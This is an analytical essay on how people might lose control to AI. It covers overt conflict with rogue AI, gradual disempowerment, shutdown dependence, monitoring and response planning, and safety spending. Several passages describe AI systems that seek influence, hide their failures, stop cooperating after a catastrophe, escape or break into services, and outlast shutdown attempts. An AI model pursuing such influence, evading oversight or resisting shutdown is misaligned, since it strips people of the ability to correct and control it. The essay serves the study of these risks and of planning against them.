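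Another reader compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Some failures may be like that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't making demands, and it isn't clear that offering them computing power would have stopped them.

Having many different AIs also weakens the selection argument. If 20 rogue AIs each independently had a 5% chance of attacking too early, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The first open conflict might then be with the least patient AI, while more capable ones were still waiting.

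## How could people lose control without any fight?

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system attacked or disobeyed anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen as companies, governments and individuals hand more of their work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Nobody would have to plan it, and it wouldn't require the sudden improvement in AI that occurs in many takeover stories. Threats and bargains wouldn't help, because there would be no opponent to threaten or bargain with.

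### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The second is that businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people for long without harming itself. This dependence may matter more than voting, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

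Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgement in nearly every role.
2. Competition pushes organisations to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. Institutions that no longer need people can neglect them at little cost.
4. As people lose influence over one institution, they also lose a means of correcting the others.
5. Eventually people can't command significant resources or affect important decisions, and may be unable to recover.

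The argument depends most on its first step. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If AI always leaves some important work that only people can do, institutions will still need people and the argument fails.

### An economy that stops needing workers

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, which they spend on things other people supply. If AI did nearly all work for less, the income would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted.

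People might not object in time, because the early years could be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI does only part of the work, then collapse before it does all of it. Workers would be getting pay rises while a strike would still hurt their employers. Fewer people would also train for jobs they expected AI to take, making it harder for people to compete with AI.

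The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but influence a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Owning shares in AI companies might protect some people, but perhaps not for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders also need to understand what their companies are doing. Someone who relies on AI to interpret the accounts, choose the directors and suggest how to vote may have little say in how the company is run, even with a large stake.

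### A culture that stops needing an audience

Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This has roughly limited how destructive ideas can be, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this limit by writing, recommending and eventually consuming much of a society's culture. AI could also test new messages on people much faster than societies learn to resist them.

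The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations posted by users and articles by journalists entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily. It still needed people to find it interesting, and the claim that culture could do without a human audience is the most speculative part of the paper.

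### A state that lives on AI profits

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. AI could make governments less dependent on citizens for all of these. Some governments that live mainly on oil revenue already depend little on their citizens' taxes. They buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers, and can more easily ignore everyone else.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A strike that halves this tax revenue costs the government 40% of its income, so ministers have to negotiate. Twenty years later, AI companies pay $90 billion of the $100 billion, and most citizens live on a monthly payment from the state. The same strike now costs the government 5% of its income, and ministers can end it by withholding the monthly payments.

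The government may have introduced those payments to support people who had lost their jobs, but they also make people depend on the state's goodwill just as the state needs theirs less. Force may not help people either. Rulers have to be careful when soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons that worked as intended would not refuse.

Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't tell from its experience whether democracy would survive if the government didn't need people for any of these things.

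Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and state may not keep one another in check, because the influence each has on the others can spread harm as easily as correct it. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same to oppose limits on automation, and each success would bring them more money for the next campaign. A state that regulated AI-made media to protect its citizens would gain power over what they could read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help less if AI-made media had already shaped what they wanted.

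### How slow erosion can end suddenly

A society might run smoothly for a long time after people have lost their influence. Two other accounts describe how it could break down.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes such a loss of control in two parts in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, while harder-to-measure goals lag behind. For example, persuading someone to vote a certain way is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might catch more burglars at first, but later hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while, officials can notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for officials to do this without AI, and they have to judge that AI by another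 set of measures.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training may produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well and look harmless. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures among automated systems when society can no longer manage without them. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from holding power after the catastrophe. People may also lose control without a visible catastrophe. Generals might give an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that every way of responding depends on the same machines that failed to carry it out.

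Christiano's story can end with people facing an AI opponent, but they discover it after they have handed over most of what they would need to fight it. Warning shots might not save them, because if companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to alarm anyone before one that is too large to survive.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative loss that ends in permanent collapse without any hostile AI. The scenario is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-made falsehoods have destroyed people's trust in what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and insecure household devices give criminals a way into other systems. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official instructions,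 and governments busy with riots at home can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

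The two kinds of ending call for different preparations. Generators, paper records and food stores would help people survive Kasirzadeh's blackout, but they would do little for the citizens of a prosperous state that no longer needs them, because the electricity there would stay on.

### Why switching AI off keeps getting harder

Growing dependence on AI wouldn't trigger an automatic shutdown, and it makes every kind of shutdown more painful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this dependence grows. A company first uses AI to write emails, then to run projects and whole departments. Business speeds up until only AI can keep pace, so the company needs still more of it. People forget how to do the work themselves. Switching the systems off would then take away people's livelihoods, much as shutting down the electricity grid would today.

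A country could pass the point of no return without noticing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI takes over another 5% of the country's essential work each year, and that people could at first take back up to 40% of that work at short notice. If they kept their skills, the country could safely switch AI off at any time in the first eight years. But if lack of practice reduced what they could take on by 3 percentage points a year, that period would end after five years, when AI did only a quarter of the work. Nothing unusual would happen at that point, so people would find out only if they tried to switch AI off.

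Armies face even stronger pressure to automate, because a government that removed AI from its forces would be weaker than its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people could lose effective control "through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

The comparison with electricity leaves open whether people who depend on AI would also lose control of it. People can't live comfortably without the grid, but they still decide who runs it, what it charges and which power stations to close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone meets neither condition, but it becomes dangerous when AI also makes the important decisions and people can no longer take back the power to make them.

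### Noticing the problem and failing to stop it

Unlike in an overt conflict, people who lose control gradually don't know what they are fighting or even roughly what victory would look like. The loss has no clear start, like the ministry's failure in the earlier example. Some people may see the danger almost immediately, while society as a whole may take decades to agree that it exists.

Christiano thinks there may never be a single moment when most people accept that things have gone wrong. Many would feel uneasy, but they would also be getting richer, and the early signs would look much like ordinary lobbying or bad management. Popular movements might demand reform without knowing which reforms would work. Governments that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

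People could agree on both the problem and the remedy and still not act, because acting first would be a serious risk. Suppose ten freight companies each spend $100 on a delivery and charge $104, and having a person check the AI's decisions would add $5 to the cost. A company that added the checks alone would lose $1 on every delivery, because its customers would go elsewhere if it raised its price. If all ten added them, they could charge $109 and make the same profit as before.

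A law could require all ten companies to pay for the checks, which is how societies usually solve this sort of problem. An eleventh company abroad could still undercut them, so countries might need a treaty as well. The more money the checks cost, the harder companies would work to evade or repeal the law. Kulveit and colleagues consider rules of this kind mostly a way to gain time. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they believe people can still intervene.

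### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would lose control so quietly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows the decline. Society barely reacts in their scenarios, whereas real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes riot. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to spoil its training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit its use.

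Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock of automation, and China's Communist Party could restrict AI for reasons of its own. The paper's title refers to a possible point at which people fear the arrival of very powerful AI so much that they redirect or stop its development before it arrives. A widely believed warning about disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

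This is a good reason to doubt any story of a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. A failed uprising can also strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also accepts that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that people could still lose control permanently.

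The success of resistance depends heavily on its timing. A general strike works while factories need workers, and a revolution has a chance while soldiers can change sides. People who rise up early have the leverage that past movements had, but once AI has replaced both the workers and the soldiers, we can learn little from the historical examples. The variety among countries is reassuring only if the cautious ones can keep up with the others.

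Resistance might also lead to fighting between people. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, facing movements of people it has impoverished or excluded. Such a conflict could be violent without any AI system taking part, and the winners might still depend on AI.

### Could well-behaved AI help people correct course?

More optimistic people expect AI to be part of the remedy. If researchers solved the alignment problem, AI systems could warn people that they were losing influence, explain a 2,000-page law in plain language, and forecast the effects of a reform. Kulveit and colleagues support some of this. They suggest better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and AI delegates that could represent people's interests at machine speed.

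They nevertheless argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to keep people in control. An honest AI adviser might correctly tell a freight company that it would earn more by dropping human checks. If the company did so, people would have a little less control over the industry, even though the AI had done its job well. The cause is competition between companies, which would continue even if every AI were perfectly obedient.

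Aligned AI would therefore help most where people don't understand what is happening. It could also help where competition is the problem, by drafting an agreement among the ten companies and checking that they all kept it. That seems plausible for freight, but rival governments would find it much harder to let one another's software inspect their armies.

Developers could instead build AI that directly tries to protect people's power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes an AI that tries to increase this power and distribute it fairly among people. The objective seems to give the AI many desirable incentives and perhaps some less desirable ones. It doesn't yet cover people's ability to influence one another's power, so it leaves out much of politics, where citizens of the state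 funded by AI profits would need the most help.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

The largest measurement so far is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for those that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

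Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Such risks were more frequent when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Some users asked AI to write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later said things like "it wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

Two other results are more worrying. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why, and the kind of users who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with these risks positively more often than usual. A company that trained its AI to please customers might therefore make it more disempowering, and customers might not choose an AI that told them to think for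 themselves.

This study covers individuals in single conversations, and mostly the potential for harm, which is much narrower than the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. By its definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who has satellite navigation isn't disempowered by being unable to navigate by the stars. That is reasonable for one traveller, but if a whole country forgot how to run its ports without AI, the loss of that skill would make it impossible to switch the AI off.

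Other work in 2026 is theoretical. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for someone who relies on an AI adviser:

*disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can now expect to achieve*

The index measures both quantities against the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 70 points alone and can now expect 60, the index is 10. An adviser who raised the expected result to 80 would make it −10. Using the original goals prevents an adviser from improving the score by persuading people to want less. But it is hard to know what someone would have achieved alone, and harder for a whole society.

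*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how institutions lose the ability to act. It assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity each year, which would leave about 43% after ten years. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%, which by the same arithmetic would leave about 74% and 20% respectively. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for governments using AI. The paper supports its choice with studies of other things, including one that found people who relied on AI lost 10–15% of a skill each month. At 10% a month, they would lose about 72% in a year, compared with the 8% the paper assumes for institutions.

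Kulveit and colleagues proposed more direct measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Governments could collect some of these figures now, but they would still need to decide what level was dangerous. If AI made a rising share of decisions, people might be losing influence, or they might have sensibly delegated dull work. Armies have the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede authority before they detect small losses of control, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment in military systems.

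### Gradual loss and overt conflict compared

| | Overt conflict | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | An AI system acts against people | Many people and organisations choose to rely on AI |
| **Opponent** | The AI system | None, though people may fight one another |
| **Warning** | An attack, a refused order or suspicious activity | Slow trends that people interpret differently |
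| **Time available** | Perhaps minutes, perhaps months | Probably years |
| **Main obstacle** | Stopping the AI before it spreads or strikes | Agreeing to give up some of AI's benefits |
| **Switching AI off** | Could end the conflict if it reaches every copy | Stops services that people need |
| **If AI does as its owners ask** | There is no rogue AI to fight | Competition still pushes people to delegate |

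Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly compares sudden and gradual loss of control. In the sudden kind, one competent AI carries out a harmful plan, so most safeguards have to be in place before anyone builds or releases it. In the gradual kind, the danger comes from many capable and useful systems that few people would want to ban, so preventing it depends mostly on whoever manages how society uses them.

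Chin offers a historical parallel for each. Chile's armed forces overthrew its elected government in one day in 1973, ending 46 years of democratic rule. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices, after traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms. Both show how a loss of control can begin, but neither loss was permanent. Share prices rebounded within half an hour, and Chile's dictatorship ended after 17 years. Chileans could outlast their rulers and eventually vote again, which might be impossible under an AI system that never aged and didn't need people's cooperation.

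Each of the two dangers can also make the other worse. A country that has handed control of its ports, payments and power stations to AI can safely switch off less if one system turns against it. And defeating a rogue AI might require giving other AI systems authority that people could not take back, as the Washington exercise suggested.

There is no good basis for saying whether a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of control is more likely. Chin doesn't assign a probability to either. In 2019, Christiano thought failure would probably not be a sudden takeover by one powerful AI, but he expected something closer to that if AI improved fast enough. In 2024, the researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of other risks from AI. He put four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. These are two people's judgements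 from before the incidents of 2026, and they don't show what experts in general think. AI has also improved quickly since 2019, which by Christiano's reasoning should make a sudden takeover more plausible than it seemed then.

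## Is it sound to plan only for conflicts that people could win?

Emergency measures can change the result only of conflicts that people could win, so it makes sense to compare the measures by how much they would help in those conflicts. This doesn't mean that such conflicts are likely, or that people should prepare only for them.

### The argument from open outcomes

The best case for planning as if people can fight back doesn't require any optimism:

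1. A plan is valuable only for the difference it makes to what happens.
2. If people would lose a conflict whatever they did, no plan would change the result. The same is true if they would win whatever they did.
3. Plans therefore matter only where the outcome is open, meaning that people's actions could change it.
4. So planners should choose whatever does the most good in the open cases.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 post about AI risk, borrows this reasoning from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind may have only one or two "outs", cards that could still win the game. The player should prepare to draw one of them, even though it probably won't come, because every other way of playing loses.

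Suppose one in five conflicts with AI is open. Regular shutdown drills would raise people's chance of winning an open conflict by 10 percentage points, and a better list of emergency contacts would raise it by 5. Across all conflicts, the drills would add 2 points and the list would add 1. If only one conflict in fifty were open, they would add 0.2 and 0.1, so the drills would still add twice as much. A planner choosing between the two doesn't need to know how many conflicts are open.

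The planner needs the probability that people could win to decide whether either measure is worthwhile. The argument for planning around winnable conflicts gives no reason to think that probability is high.

Whether people can change an outcome also depends on when they act. A conflict with a superintelligence might be unwinnable once it starts, yet people could have avoided it two years earlier by not building the system. Gruetzemacher leaves such conflicts out of the response plan, but people could prevent them, so by the argument's own logic they still belong in safety policy.

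Another difficulty, raised by commenters on the Magic post, is that nobody knows all the ways people might survive AI, whereas a Magic player knows what is in their own deck. Someone who acts on the only out they can think of may spoil other outs without noticing, and a hundred people playing to different outs might interfere with one another.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive:

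- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

These kinds of survival call for different actions. If survival depends on a ban, people should use AI accidents to win support for one. If it depends on detecting and disabling dangerous systems, they should try very hard to prevent accidents. If it depends on the AI's goals, they should try to create conditions in which AI is content to coexist with them. A government told only to act as if the outcome is open wouldn't know which action to put first. It would have to estimate which kind of survival was most likely, which the argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

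### Counting the convenient assumptions

Debates about AI usually begin by assuming that humanity will survive, as Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with destruction and ask what would prevent it. Emergency planners could do the same. Starting from defeat, a plan to shut down a rogue AI might need five things to go right:

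- Monitoring detects the AI before it has spread.
- Officials agree in time that the alarm is real.
- They have the means to switch the AI off.
- No hidden copy survives.
- Society survives the shutdown.

Suppose a plan depends on five assumptions, one of which is that monitoring works. If each has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the plan has a 0.5⁵ chance of working, or about 3%. A planner could easily miss this, because the argument for planning only for conflicts that people could win seems to justify each assumption separately. If monitoring fails, people lose anyway, so the planner assumes that it works, and then reasons the same way about the other four.

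Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" warned against this kind of planning. He thought humanity was very likely doomed, and worried that people facing such odds would assume away one unpleasant fact after another until they were planning for a world unlike the real one. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person can safely make such an assumption about once.

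The Magic post accepts the warning, but distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for people to survive. Almost any successful plan would need monitoring, so an engineer can reasonably spend a career on it even if the other four steps will probably fail. The mistake is to assume that monitoring will work, because that does nothing to raise its 50% chance of working.

The 3% may be too low. If monitoring catches an AI early, the AI is probably fairly weak, so the remaining steps are more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, all five steps would succeed against a weak AI and all would fail against a strong one, so the plan would work half the time if half of rogue AIs were weak. The plan would then depend on one large assumption, that the AI is weak, and planners should state that assumption and ask how long it will remain true.

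A forum post, *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, accuses AI companies and safety researchers of acting as if they were almost certain that the problems aren't hard. Companies plan to have AI solve the alignment problem for them, although nobody knows how reliable that method is. But people aren't always optimistic just because it is convenient. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. That was before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. If good news led Dalrymple to lower the estimate, it should also be possible for bad news to raise it, unlike an assumption made for convenience.

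### How a good response plan can make people less safe

Some measures that help in winnable conflicts do harm in unwinnable ones. A response plan can have this effect if it persuades a company to release an AI system sooner. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect to be protected from the consequences.

Suppose half of all failures lead to winnable conflicts, which people would always win with a good response plan and always lose without one. A company can test its new model for a year, which leaves a 10% chance of failure, or for three months, which leaves a 25% chance.

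| | Chance of failure | Chance of losing a winnable conflict | Chance of losing an unwinnable one | Total chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No plan, a year of testing** | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **Plan, a year of testing** | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| **Plan, three months of testing** | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The plan halves the danger if the company still tests for a year, but if the company relies on the plan to release the model early, people are worse off than with no plan. A planner who considered only winnable conflicts would miss this, because people win every winnable conflict in both the second and third rows.

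Published methods for judging whether AI is safe enough to release already let companies count their ability to respond after release as evidence of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a developer that runs many AI systems, any of which might attempt something catastrophic. Suppose ten systems would each make one attempt, each with a 10% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if the developer caught every failed attempt and withdrew all its systems after the first, only the first attempt would matter, and the risk would be 10%.

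That reasoning is valid, but it depends on what the developer would actually do. If the developer had only a 50% chance of withdrawing everything, the risk would be about 38%. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The incident shows how soon a company may want to resume work, although it wasn't an attempted catastrophe.

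Developers could use resilience in the same way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that a developer might argue that its models will make society more robust, for instance by finding and fixing software weaknesses, so that releasing them could be safe on balance even if some people misused them. This may be true of some models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", so a company that relied on them fully would probably release its models too soon. Stix and colleagues add that protections may stop working as AI becomes more capable and companies gain more by giving it access to critical systems.

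These works show how a company could justify an early release, but they are not evidence that any company has made one for this reason. Delaying release may also gain little time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gains a few months at most, and that resilience should therefore be the urgent priority. This argument is strong for capabilities that anyone will soon be able to download, but weaker for a company's most advanced model, which could escape from the company's computers before any rival had built an equivalent.

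Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the worry about safety measures much further, arguing that such measures could make an AI failure worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk four feet up. The chalk would help the climber get higher without preventing the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a death. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain and more powerful AI fails more disastrously, safety measures that only postpone the failure until AI is more powerful would do harm. They might also make AI look safe, attract more investment, and so speed up its development.

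An obvious reply is to reduce the harm an AI catastrophe would do, which is the purpose of response and resilience measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that some measures could both prevent a catastrophe and reduce its harm, just as handles on a rock face could keep a climber from falling and also give them something to grab on the way down. But they think reducing the harm would be very hard, because every measure relies on fallible people and equipment, and repairing damage takes more precision than causing it.

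Softening measures might also make the date of failure less predictable. If the damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average date is the same, but the average damage is (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34 units.

A LessWrong post about the paper, *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, objects that the paper overlooks the main safety measure people are arguing for, pausing or halting development, which in the story would mean asking the climber to come down. The paper does mention a ban on some research as a possible conclusion. Its argument therefore works best against measures that only make it easier to keep building more powerful AI, and only if a disaster is certain. *The control paradox*, written after the 2026 incidents, likewise argues that early disasters would be less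 severe than later ones, though its author considers it immoral to call for weaker controls.

### What fatalism costs

Assuming that defeat is certain can also be convenient, because it gives people an excuse not to prepare. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think engineers could build defences that hold up even against a superintelligence, and they complain that much of the discussion assumes "a kind of inevitability and fatalism". Gruetzemacher partly blames the same attitude for the shortage of work on emergency response.

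Some of the neglected preparations would be useful in almost any disaster, so they would be worth making even if they never helped anyone defeat an AI. For example, researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no country has acted on their findings.

Fatalism may not be the main reason for the neglect. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a coordinated response benefits all of society while a few organisations bear the costs. A company that spent $10 million on a shared emergency system might save everyone else $1 billion and gain little itself. This seems to explain companies' behaviour better than fatalism does, since few people who thought defeat was certain would build the systems that could defeat them. Gruetzemacher's explanation fits safety researchers better. If Mengesha is right, convincing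 people that they can beat a rogue AI won't be enough, and companies will also need binding commitments, shared procedures and permanent coordinating bodies.

Fatalism could also make a beatable AI more dangerous. In the earlier example of the shipping firm, engineers shut down every copy of the escaped agent with 34 hours to spare. Managers who believed that any escaped AI had already won might have spent the available time trying to negotiate with it instead, and lost as a result. Gruetzemacher points out that threatening to shut down an AI deters it only if the threat is credible. An AI that knew its opponents considered resistance pointless would have less reason to hold back.

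Despair also affects the people working on the problem. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* observes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of whatever gives them the best chance. According to the Magic post, one leading alignment researcher lost motivation after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Other people may turn to desperate schemes, and one commenter warned that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

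Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post proposed that, rather than give up, people try to increase the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, a scale on which doubling the odds always counts the same. Going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 2 to 99 raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 2%. Going from even odds to 2 to 1 raises it from 50% to 67%. The two steps are equal on this scale, although the second adds about 17 times as many percentage points. The scale may therefore help people stay motivated when the odds are terrible, but it's a poor guide to where their effort would do the most good.

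### A war plan for a minor failure

Most AI failures that people notice are nothing like a war. RAND lists recent cases of AI agents leaking sensitive information, wiping companies' code or hacking other agents within a firm, and of chatbots giving harmful advice. A national shutdown would do far more damage than any of these.

False alarms would be common even with a good detector, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose officials receive 1,000 alarms a year, one of which is caused by a rogue AI that threatens the country, and that they always recognise the real one and dismiss 99% of the others. About ten false alarms would still get through, so each remaining alarm would have about a one in eleven chance of being real.

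If officials cut the country's networks every time they suspected a rogue AI, at a cost of $30 billion each time, and were wrong ten times out of eleven, they would spend $330 billion for each rogue AI they stopped. That would be worth it to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, but not if the AI could do only $100 billion of damage.

Some safeguards against a powerful AI would make false alarms worse. Gruetzemacher suggests that critical infrastructure may need standing instructions to shut down if nobody can reach the people in charge of it. This would stop an AI from winning by cutting communications. But a storm or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut communications, and the instructions would then cause a blackout as well. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems automatically if someone tampers with them, which would let a vandal cause an outage.

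Needless shutdowns also do lasting harm. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), which covers automated emergency systems in general, warns that false alarms erode people's trust, though it describes missed emergencies as more dangerous. False alarms can also lead to missed emergencies. After several needless shutdowns, officials may wait too long to act on a real alarm, or operators may override it.

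Gruetzemacher's escalating measures would limit these harms, because officials would start with the mildest. That order suits a slow opponent or the minor failures people usually see. But a fast opponent could spread while officials tried the milder measures, so the plan may be too slow for the failure people fear most.

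## Where should safety money go if winning is uncertain?

Donors, companies and governments have to divide their safety money between prevention, response and resilience without knowing whether a conflict with AI is coming or what kind it would be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who proposed these three layers of defence, also worked out a simple way to compare spending on them. Applying it to AI requires an estimate of how often people could win, but a rough estimate is often enough.

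### Three chances multiplied together

A threat ends in disaster only if it gets past every layer. The chance of that is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response then fails, and *e* is the chance that resilience then fails too. In the original paper, the three failures lead to a catastrophe, a global catastrophe and finally human extinction. For a loss of control over AI, the last step could also be a society too badly damaged to regain control.

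Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%. Halving any one of the three lowers it to 4%, so a funder should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. Percentage points are a poor guide because taking 10 points off *c* would halve the risk, while taking 10 points off *g* would only lower it from 8% to 7%.

Halving a chance of failure that is close to 100% is usually expensive. If response fails 98% of the time, halving that means raising its success rate from 2% to 51%. After a large asteroid hit, for example, people could probably do little to keep the damage from spreading around the world. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and not on response.

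The same reasoning supports spending nothing on response to a rogue AI only for someone who is sure that people would lose. Astronomers can measure an asteroid before it arrives, but nobody can tell in advance whether the first dangerous AI will be a clumsy agent on rented servers or a superintelligence. An 88% failure rate could mean that response is nearly useless against every AI, or that it is useless against most and fairly good against the rest. In the second case, response may still be worth funding.

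### What is a response worth if it often can't help?

Suppose, for illustration, that response can help in 30% of the cases in which prevention fails, and that people lose the other 70% whatever they do. Suppose also that response now fails in 60% of the cases where it can help, and that new spending would cut that to 30%.

- Before the spending, response fails overall with a chance of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.
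- Afterwards, the chance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

The money has halved the failure rate in the cases it can affect but lowered the overall rate by only about a tenth. A 10% cut in the chance that prevention fails, say from 0.20 to 0.18, would do almost exactly as much good.

The result changes a lot with the 30%:

| Cases in which response can help | Response fails, before | Response fails, after | Equivalent cut in the chance that prevention fails |
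|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.98 | 0.965 | 1.5% |
| **10%** | 0.96 | 0.93 | 3% |
| **30%** | 0.88 | 0.79 | 10% |
| **50%** | 0.80 | 0.65 | 19% |
| **80%** | 0.68 | 0.44 | 35% |

If the same money would cut the chance that prevention fails by 15%, it is better spent on prevention unless response can help in more than about 42% of cases. If it would cut that chance by only 5%, the threshold falls to about 16%. Two people who think that 50% and 90% of conflicts are winnable would therefore choose response in both examples, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before spending the money. People whose estimates are 30% and 50% might need to, because they would choose differently in the first example.

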